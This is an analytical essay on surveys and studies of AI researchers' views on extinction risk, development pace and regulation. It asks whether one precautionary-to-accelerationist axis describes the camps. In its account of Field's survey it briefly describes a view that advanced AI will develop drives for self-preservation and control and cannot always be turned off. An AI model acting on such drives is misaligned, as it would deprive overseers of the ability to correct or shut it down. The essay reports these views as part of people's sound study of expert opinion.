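In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published in six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 who responded. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

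Both results can be true because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about fake videos, which she sees every week. If the people in the two surveys hold the same views, then out of every 100 researchers, 47 would give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar when asked directly, and about three would name it as their greatest worry. At least 44 of the 47 would therefore name something else.

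The two teams also asked about different things. AI Impacts asked about future advances, while people answering the UCL question could think about the AI they already use. The AI Impacts question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, so the probabilities people gave include futures in which humans survive.

The 3% figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Someone afraid that terrorists will use AI to make a virus would probably count under malicious use, however many deaths they had in mind. One person wrote that AGI is approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", and the team put this under general safety (1.6%). Adding general safety, advanced AI (2.0%), disempowerment (1.0%), and alignment and control to existential risk brings the total to 12%. That is an upper limit for these categories, since some answers may count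 twice.

Bias was chosen by 4.5% of respondents, only slightly more than the 3.4% who chose existential risk. Because the question allowed only one answer, these low figures don't prove that researchers are indifferent to either discrimination or extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. The long list of everyday worries supports this, but the answers about AGI fit it less well: 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, and people can think it inevitable without expecting it soon, so these answers are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view but are hardly evidence for it.

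### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked its respondents about extinction-level outcomes in two ways. For one question, they imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three questions, chosen at random, that covered extinction-level outcomes more directly.

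| What people estimated in 2023 | Median answer | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence turning out extremely badly | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

Respondents gave a higher probability of extinction when asked about losing control of AI than when asked about AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so the group was inconsistent but no individual was. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

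Wording made a much bigger difference to forecasts of when AI will match people. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are nearly 70 years apart.

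O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability is a mistake because it treats researchers as experts on the future, hides the variety and uncertainty of their views and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The survey's funding came from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, had already replied to similar criticism in its *FAQ*. She points out that four differently worded questions produced similar results, with medians of 5% or 10%, which is a good answer to the charge that one badly worded question created the finding. The charge that the survey hides how much answers varied also seems unfair, since AI Impacts published their spread, which *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports was 0% to 100%.

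The complaint that people will give a number whether or not they have a considered view is harder to answer. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about the social impact of AI smarter than people. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in two ways. The estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when people first saw the odds of some rare events.

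AI researchers work with numbers and may be harder to sway. Those who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities, which suggests that the high numbers don't come only from people who had never considered the question, though people who already fear AI may spend more time thinking about it. The safest reading of the AI Impacts results is that a large share of researchers can't rule out a catastrophe, but the difference between 5% and 10% means very little.

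### Who answers, and who doesn't

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so the results could be far off. In the second row of the table, 47% of respondents gave extinction a 10% chance. Among everyone contacted, the share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the people who ignored the invitation would have given that answer, to 92%, if all of them would have.

Neither extreme is likely. AI Impacts paid people to take part and said little about the topic in its invitation, so that people with strong views on extinction would have no special reason to accept. It also found that most groups responded at similar rates. These precautions are sensible, but they can't show how the 85% who didn't respond would have answered.

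The UCL team had a lower response rate and did not pay participants. It invited 99,516 people, of whom 7.6% started the survey and about 4% (4,260) were included in the final analysis. Of those 4,260, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Their sample was also drawn from anyone who had posted an AI paper, including scientists who only apply AI tools and social scientists who study them, whereas AI Impacts surveyed authors who had published at the top technical venues. These different samples may explain some of the difference between the two surveys' results.

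Selection matters far more when people volunteer because of the subject. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience nearly the same extinction question that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. The audience's average answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and came more than two years later, but the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap.

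People who work on safety inside AI companies are another unrepresentative group. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, and called that absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

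Nanda's minimum estimate of the risk is about the same as the typical answer in the broad surveys. He may differ from most researchers in how he responds to it, since he says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk.

### Have researchers become more worried?

Surveys from 2016 to 2023 show no clear trend in researchers' estimates of the risk. In 2016, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave machine intelligence a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly. The median was 2% in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of 524 researchers, according to Grace and colleagues, and 5% again in 2022 and 2023.

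The share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The first survey took place before ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement, and the second took place after them. The answers to this question give no sign that the warnings of 2023 made AI researchers more worried.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the results in detail. About 10% of the people invited replied. The median answer to the general question about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, double the previous year's.

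The average rose much less than the median, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median jumped because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 47 of 100 researchers answer 10% or more and the other 53 answer 5% or less, the median is 5% or lower. If four of those 53 then change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, even though the other 96 researchers haven't changed their minds. Something like this seems to have happened, since 47% gave at least 10% on the general question in 2023, and 51% did so in 2024 across all three direct questions.

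The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and came long before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Portfolio, the survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. These researchers know the most about the newest models.

### Faster or slower?

AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

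| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |

Few of the well-known accelerationists are AI researchers, but these answers suggest that many in the field want faster progress. In 2023, 16% chose "much faster" and 5% chose "much slower". By 2024, the share choosing "much slower" had risen to 9%.

AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in the speed of AI progress would affect all projects equally. This removes the fear that a rival will get ahead, so a researcher who opposes a pause by one company or one country could still choose "slower". But the question measures what would make respondents hopeful, not what they want governments to do. Someone who would welcome faster progress might also support licences for the largest models.

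O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a smaller survey in which 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were asked about goals rather than speed. Of these, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23%, again a substantial minority, chose pursuing AGI.

The UCL survey also shows that what researchers expect AI to do is an unreliable guide to how fast they want it developed. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable). Believing that AGI is inevitable seems to make both enthusiasm and fear more likely, though probably in different people.

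Opinion may have changed since then. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and almost 40% wanted companies to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears to be the same poll and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

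The poll of 103 people is weak evidence that support for slowing down has grown from a third of researchers to more than half. Its margin of error would be about ten percentage points even with a random sample, and it came a few weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Its question was about the most advanced systems, whereas AI Impacts asked about progress in general.

Researchers agree much more about safety research. The share who think society should give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. In 2023 it gave half the respondents an extra example about bias, which made no difference to the answers.

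Support for safety research doesn't make someone precautionary. At least some of the 72% who supported it must have wanted AI progress to continue at its current speed or faster, because only 34% wanted it slower. Many supporters may also think the public debate is poorly informed. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

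### Bias, misinformation and surveillance

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern eleven worrying scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In 2023, 86% said substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI making it easy to spread false information, and 79% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73% both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, the scenario closest to surveillance, and for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. It was 71% for growing economic inequality. Bias that makes unjust situations worse, for example in hiring, ranked sixth.

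The 2024 answers were similar, with 83% of respondents substantially or extremely concerned about false information, 46% about a powerful AI system with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe, and 43% about such systems reducing people's role in making decisions.

In 2024, 51% of surveyed researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but fewer than half thought a catastrophe caused by badly set goals deserved substantial concern. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, noticed the same mismatch in the 2023 results and found it contradictory, since a 10% chance of extinction would extremely concern him.

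The scope of the concern question partly explains the mismatch, because it covered only the next thirty years and named particular causes. A researcher might expect AI to become dangerous in 2080, or fear a war between countries armed with AI more than a disobedient machine. But some people probably answered 10% without thinking it had any implications, which is another reason not to treat these figures as firm beliefs.

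When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime, as did the British public in an earlier survey. Bias was the greatest worry of 8% of the women and 4% of the men who answered the open question. Men made up four-fifths of the sample, so the overall figure for bias would have been somewhat higher in a field with equal numbers of men and women.

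Few researchers rank bias as their main concern, but many support measures that ethics-focused researchers ask for. Almost everyone in the UCL survey agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the effects of those systems. More than 65% wanted some limit on training models with publicly available text and images, such as a right to opt out.

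### What a panel of experts ranked highest

A survey records first reactions. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times, and between rounds they read one another's anonymized reasons and can change their answers. This lets them correct misunderstandings without having to defer to the most famous participant.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a study of this kind in three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each one, they judged how likely the harm was to reach each of five levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert gave the five levels 5%, 10%, 35%, 30% and 20%, for example, the average severity would be

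(0.05 × 1) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.5

Assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel expected the most severe harm from these five:

1. AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons
2. competition that pushes developers or states to release unsafe systems
3. people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks
4. the concentration of power
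5. false information

Dangerous capabilities and competition both averaged 3.49, but the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

"Catastrophe" has a much lower threshold here than in the AI Impacts survey. It could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. It would therefore be wrong to report that the experts see a one-in-five chance of mass death by 2030.

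The panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but discrimination didn't reach the top five. The scale may partly explain its ranking. Although the scale included harm to civil rights, a harm that deprives many people of a job or a loan is easier to overlook than one that kills a million people at once.

The panel's ranking doesn't favour one camp either. Saeri and colleagues also asked the panel what would happen if organisations took practical steps to reduce the risks. The panel still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two of them, dangerous capabilities and weapons, are typical concerns of AI safety researchers. Ethics-focused researchers have warned for years about the other three: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

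### How many researchers fit one camp?

Counting the researchers who fit one position cleanly would require each person's forecast, greatest worry and preferred pace of progress. The main published results give these separately, so they don't show how much they overlap. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% wanted slower progress, and 47% of those asked the general question put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The share who did both could be anything from none to 35%. AI Impacts has released its anonymised data, but it put many questions to random subsets of respondents, so even the raw answers cover only part of the sample. Severin Field did look for groups with shared views, but in a much smaller survey of 111 experts.

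Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were neither pure optimists nor pure pessimists, since 64% thought both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes possible. While 68% thought machine intelligence more likely to turn out well than badly, nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

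Bao, Calice and Brossard come closest to a count. They asked 2,352 AI scientists about a range of risks and benefits and used a statistical method to find groups who answered alike. O'Donovan and colleagues report the result:

| Group | Share of AI scientists | Share of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
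| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Only about 30% of the scientists were clearly positive or clearly sceptical. The largest group expected both great benefits and great risks, two views that count as opposites under the popular labels.

Some of the other 70% may still belong to a camp, because an ambivalent researcher can have a definite position. Amodei and Bostrom, for example, both have high hopes and serious fears, but Amodei wants AI to develop more slowly, while in Bostrom's models the best choice is sometimes to launch superintelligence at once. Bao and colleagues would presumably put both men in the ambivalent group, and would have to ask about pace to tell them apart.

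## Does one axis from precaution to acceleration fit?

People who talk about doomers and accelerationists usually imagine a single axis that runs from those who most want to slow AI down to those who most want to speed it up. A person's position on this axis can show how fast they want AI to develop, but the labels suggest that it also shows what they think about extinction, regulation and AGI. We can test whether it does by checking which groups agree with each other on which issues.

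### What one axis requires

Suppose we place the three groups on a line from precaution to acceleration and ask them a yes-or-no question. If the line explains their answers, a single point on it separates everyone who says yes from everyone who says no. That point might be near the precautionary end for a question about a six-month pause and near the accelerationist end for a question about safety tests.

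If the groups are in the order A, B, C on one axis, a single cut can separate A or C from the other two, but not B. Three groups can answer a yes-or-no question in eight ways, and a single cut allows six of them. It rules out the two in which B disagrees with both A and C.

If each of the three groups stands alone against the other two on some issue, no single axis fits, because the group in the middle would always side with at least one of the others. The three-sided scheme of 2023 described alliances that fit this pattern, but those descriptions were one person's impressions. The public statements of people in each group are better evidence.

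### Three issues that divide the groups differently

| Issue | Precautionary | Ethics-focused | Accelerationist | Who stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is extinction a priority now? | Yes | No | No | Precautionary |
| Should AI companies face binding rules? | Yes | Yes | No | Accelerationist |
| Is AGI that would transform society near? | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Ethics-focused |

The three groups' positions on extinction risk are fairly clear. Precautionary researchers signed a statement that called reducing it a global priority. The four *Stochastic Parrots* authors said the powerful digital minds that others warned about were imaginary, and Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error.

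Precautionary and ethics-focused researchers both want regulation, and Bristow and colleagues say the two camps support many of the same proposals. Scher and colleagues want an international treaty, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, want laws on disclosure and liability. Andreessen and the founders of e/acc see heavy regulation as a threat to progress.

Ethics-focused researchers can distrust the extinction warnings and still want rules. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper about evaluating generative AI. Other critics accused the signatories of trying to protect their companies from competitors. These critics object to who would write the rules and whom they would serve, whereas Andreessen objects to having rules at all.

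The answers about AGI are the least certain. *PRISM* (2025), a proposed framework for AI alignment, groups doomers with accelerationists because both focus on distant outcomes, whether extinction or utopia, while people concerned with the near term put immediate social harms first. The University College London survey gives this grouping some support, because respondents who believed AGI is inevitable were more likely to be enthusiastic and also more likely to be fearful. But the question wasn't about when AGI would arrive, and some ethics-focused researchers may expect it soon.

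If these answers are roughly right, every order fails on one issue:

- with ethics-focused researchers in the middle, the line fails on AGI
- with accelerationists in the middle, it fails on binding rules
- with precautionary researchers in the middle, it fails on extinction

Two dimensions are enough to fit all three issues. One is how soon a researcher expects AGI, and the other is how strict they want the rules to be. Precautionary researchers expect AGI soon and want strict rules, accelerationists expect it soon and want looser rules, and ethics-focused researchers expect it later and want strict rules. The third issue, whether to treat extinction as a priority, doesn't need its own dimension because the people who do so are those who both expect AGI soon and want to restrain it. LeCun roughly fits the remaining combination, doubting that AGI is near and disliking strict rules.

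A flat map can fit any of the eight possible sets of answers from three groups, as long as the groups aren't in a straight line, so two dimensions would have fitted whatever the groups had said. The test shows that one simple axis is too few, but it doesn't show that expectations about AGI and support for rules are the right two dimensions. A test with four groups could fail, because a flat map allows only 14 of the 16 possible sets of answers.

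The test also treats each group as if all its members agreed. A survey could avoid this by asking the same researchers all three questions. If one axis were enough, each question would divide it at no more than one point, so the three questions would create at most four segments. Everyone in a segment would give the same answers. Apart from a few mistakes, researchers should then give no more than four of the eight possible sets of answers.

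### A model in which the middle can stand alone

A defender of the single axis could reply that it is too strict to expect each issue to divide people at one point on the axis. In politics, the two extremes often oppose the middle. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) describes US Supreme Court cases in which liberal and conservative justices dissent from the same decision for contradictory reasons. Statisticians handle such cases with unfolding models, which assume that people support a proposal when it is close to their own view and can reject it from either side.

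Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, built an unfolding model for votes in the US House of Representatives. Each vote has three points on the line: the bill, the situation without it, and a policy more extreme than the bill. In the model, apart from some random variation, members vote for the bill if it is the closest point to their own position and against it if either of the other two is closer.

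Suppose the line runs from 0 to 10, with the present situation at 2, the bill at 5 and the more extreme policy at 8. The cuts are halfway between these points, at 3.5 and 6.5, so only members between those values vote yes. A member at 1 votes no because the bill goes too far, and a member at 9 votes no because it doesn't go far enough. Lei and Rodriguez found that, in every House from 1987 to 2022, this model fitted the votes better than a standard model with one cut, even after they allowed for its greater complexity.

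With the same method, a single axis from precaution to acceleration can fit researchers' views on AGI timelines, extinction and binding rules. If ethics-focused researchers are in the middle, only the middle endorses the claim that "AGI is still far away". For extinction and binding rules, the model can still split researchers at one point on the axis, by moving one of the "no" points so far out that nobody chooses it.

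Some opinions do work this way. Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, give the example of a survey item about whether there are more important issues than undocumented immigration. A person who wants open borders and a person who wants mass deportations could easily give the same answer, since both care a lot about immigration. Similarly, precautionary researchers and accelerationists may both consider AGI the most important issue in AI, while ethics-focused researchers don't.

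Unfolding also weakens some evidence for two dimensions. Many common methods of analysing surveys assume that agreement with a statement rises or falls steadily along the scale. When agreement instead peaks in the middle, these methods can produce a second dimension that isn't there. An analyst who finds two dimensions in researchers' answers would need to rule this out before rejecting the single axis.

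But saving the axis this way means it no longer measures pace. Someone who rejects a bill as too timid is using the same scale as someone who rejects it as too radical. When AGI will arrive has no such connection with speed, since wanting AI to develop a little faster or slower gives nobody a reason to expect AGI later. Precautionary researchers and accelerationists also tend to expect AGI for the same reason, which is recent progress.

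Gebru wants slow AI, which puts her close to Scher on a scale of pace, but on the unfolded line her doubts about AGI put her in the middle, between Scher and Andreessen. That line may summarise her answers correctly, but a reader who saw only her position on it would wrongly conclude that she wants a moderate pace.

### What a middle score can hide

Averaging a person's survey answers can lead to the same mistake. In this invented example, answers to each question range from 1 (most precautionary) to 5 (most accelerationist), and 3 means undecided.

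| Question | Ethics-focused researcher | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Is extinction from AI a priority now? | 5 | 3 |
| Do people exaggerate catastrophic risk? | 5 | 3 |
| Should AI companies face binding rules? | 1 | 3 |
| Should AI companies slow down? | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

The ethics-focused researcher, who has a definite opinion on every question, gets the same score of 3 as the moderate, who has none. A government trying to please people in the middle might offer voluntary guidelines on catastrophic risk. The moderate might accept them, but the ethics-focused researcher would get nothing she had asked for.

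Political scientists have found a similar mixture at the midpoint of the left-right scale, including real centrists, people who combine left-wing and right-wing views, and people who don't know what "left" and "right" mean.

Reporting how much each person's answers vary would distinguish the two people in the table, but not every pair of people who disagree. For example, the head of an AI company might fear extinction but oppose both binding rules and a slowdown, giving answers of 1, 1, 5 and 5. Those answers would have the same average and variation as the ethics-focused researcher's, even though the two people disagree on all four questions. Separate scores for risk and policy would distinguish them.

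### Two clusters of beliefs

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find groups in data rather than assume them. It surveyed 111 AI experts on how strongly they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

Field found that people who agreed that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. He called this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

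This table gives the average level of agreement in each profession, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that misbehaves | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
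| Technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field's results support a single axis more than his two named clusters might suggest. Each cluster is a set of correlated beliefs, and the two could easily be opposite ends of one scale. Field also asked the experts when AGI should be built, and their answers correlated strongly with their beliefs about risk. Experts who wanted AGI built soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AI off, while those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8.

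However, an ethics-focused group could hardly have appeared in this survey. Field took the nine statements from 42 interviews in which experts had responded to standard arguments for existential risk. He used a language model to extract their main objections and turned the most common into survey items. None of the nine is about bias, surveillance or exploited labour. A researcher who audits lending software might well agree that AI is a tool and that people overstate catastrophic risk. Her answers would then look like those of an engineer who wants AGI as fast as possible, because none of the statements covers the issues on which they differ.

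When Field asked about misconceptions, some respondents raised the missing view themselves. One said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another objected to the assumption that catastrophe must come from rogue AI and, much as Kasirzadeh does, pointed to slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

One of the nine statements didn't fit the axis. It said that some AI systems may have a welfare of their own that people should care about. Of the respondents, 57% agreed, and answers to it had little connection with respondents' other beliefs. The survey was designed around objections to AI safety, so a broader one would probably include more questions that the axis can't explain.

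The sample also limits what we can conclude. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample and gave extreme answers to several questions. A small group with extreme answers can strengthen correlations across the whole sample, so the axis might be weaker among ordinary machine-learning researchers.

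Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Among those with a good grasp of the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, but worry about AI could also lead people to learn the vocabulary.

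### Where the arguments about extinction divide

In a second study, *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined arguments instead of survey answers. Their material was nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used two language models to break each guest's arguments into separate claims, and a third to compare the results and make the final decision. They then paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that could not both be true.

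Some disagreements depend on others. For example, if two people came to agree on whether AI will improve gradually, they might also agree on whether developers will have time to add safeguards. Koçak and colleagues call disagreements that don't depend on any others "roots".

| Kind of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
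| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Forecasts and beliefs about causes accounted for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of the claims. Factual claims were common but caused much less disagreement.

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so engineers can add safeguards along the way, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks people could use well-behaved AI systems to stop dangerous ones. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure. The models found seven disagreements between them and traced these to three questions: whether progress will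 be gradual, whether good systems could contain bad ones, and whether past success with other technologies is relevant to a disaster that nobody survives.

Koçak and colleagues summarise the whole debate about extinction with one axis, design versus emergence. People at one end think developers can anticipate and control what AI does, while those at the other think its abilities and failures will go beyond what anyone foresees. This closely resembles Field's contrast between a controllable tool and an uncontrollable agent. Two studies with quite different methods therefore suggest that a single axis describes opinions about extinction reasonably well.

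Other risks seem to need other axes. Arguments about jobs were mainly about whether new work would replace lost work, as it has after earlier inventions. Arguments about AI companions were mainly about whether they add to human relationships or replace them. Values seemed to matter more there, although there were too few arguments for a firm conclusion. A single axis would cover all these risks only if a person's view on extinction predicted their views on jobs and companions.

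The podcast gives mixed evidence on whether one axis fits. When a guest's conclusion covered several topics, the guest usually took the same attitude (optimistic, neutral or pessimistic) to all of them, but in 174 of 1,047 such conclusions (17%) the attitude differed between topics. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine, for example, was unworried about AI becoming too capable but worried about unreliable systems and human misuse. The 17% probably understates how much people's attitudes vary, since topics in the same conclusion are often closely related. Comparing what each guest said in separate conclusions would be a better test.

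We also learn little from the study about the dispute between precautionary and ethics-focused researchers, because Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists about the same risk. They would group an ethics-focused guest who thought the danger of extinction was exaggerated with optimists such as Andreessen. But her main disagreement with a precautionary researcher may be about which harm to address first. Bristow and colleagues think values contribute to that disagreement, and comparing forecasts about extinction would not reveal it.

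The method also warrants caution. Podcast guests are famous people whom one host wanted to interview, and many of them aren't AI researchers. Guests left 42.5% of their value claims unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this tested whether the models had represented each argument accurately, not whether they had classified the disagreements correctly. Still, a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts, which makes the result more credible.

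### The best case for one axis

The single axis may predict votes better than it describes beliefs. A vote reduces a complicated set of opinions to yes or no, and people with different reasons often vote the same way. Political scientists routinely use one axis to summarise the votes of legislators who disagree on many issues.

The three issues above give a rough idea of how well a single axis could fit. If ethics-focused researchers are in the middle and each issue divides the axis at one point, the axis gets eight of the nine answers in the table right. Guessing the majority answer on each issue would get six right. The only error is ethics-focused researchers' answer about AGI, a forecast that no legislature would put to a vote, so the axis gets every answer about binding rules right.

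Some cooperation fits the same pattern. Bristow and colleagues list several open letters as examples of alliances between the two camps. The letters concerned including general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act, restricting deepfakes, and protecting independent researchers who test AI systems. Häggström's proposed alliance between AI ethics and AI safety would also put both on the same side against accelerationists. A line from more restraint to less could be enough for a lobbyist counting likely votes on legal liability.

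A single axis would be less useful for predicting support for a bill that divided people who want restraint. Suppose a bill required licences for the largest models but did nothing about discrimination. Accelerationists would oppose it as too strict. Some ethics-focused researchers might oppose it too, because it would protect large companies from competition and ignore the people AI already harms. In that case, only precautionary researchers would support it. An axis with ethics-focused researchers in the middle could still predict this vote. But it would fail if the next bill covered only biased hiring software and precautionary researchers considered that bill a waste of time.

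We don't know how often this would happen. To find out, someone would have to ask researchers to vote on a range of realistic bills and check how many of the votes a single axis could predict. If it predicted nearly all of them, the axis would be worth keeping for policy, even if it described researchers' views imperfectly.

### Four researchers compared

Four well-known researchers show how much a single position leaves out. The table summarises their public statements from 2023 to January 2026.

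| | Yoshua Bengio | Yann LeCun | Timnit Gebru | Arvind Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is very powerful AI near? | It could be | Not with language models | Doubts it | Expects gradual change over decades |
| Is extinction a priority? | Yes | No | No, a distraction | No, a speculative risk |
| Do present harms come first? | No | No | Yes | Concerned, but wants resilience to many risks |
| What pace? | Slower | Has not asked for a slowdown | Slower | Neither a pause nor acceleration |
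| What rules? | No superintelligence until it is safe | None that would harm open models | Disclosure and liability | Ordinary regulation, no bans |

Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so most people would put him near the precautionary end. But he also worries that powerful people could use AI to harm everyone else, a concern for which Bristow and colleagues cite a 2024 essay of his. This brings him closer to Gebru than their public dispute in 2023 would suggest, although they disagree about whether AI itself could become the danger.

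LeCun is often called an accelerationist. Field cites him as believing that the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, compared with Yampolskiy's estimate of 99%. But LeCun has given up on language models, which many accelerationists are excited about. His complaint that Anthropic wanted to use regulation to eliminate open-source rivals also resembles accusations that ethics-focused researchers have made against large AI companies.

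Gebru and Narayanan both worry about surveillance, inequality and exploited labour, and both doubt that AI will soon escape human control. But only Gebru wants to slow AI down. Narayanan accepts that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it came soon, so better evidence that such a system was close could change his mind about the risk without changing his values.

No single axis puts Bengio, Gebru, LeCun and Narayanan in a consistent order. Only Bengio treats extinction as a priority and only Gebru clearly puts present harms first, so they have to be at opposite ends. But both call for a slowdown, while LeCun and Narayanan, who would be between them, do not. The order is still inconsistent if Narayanan is also counted as putting present harms first.

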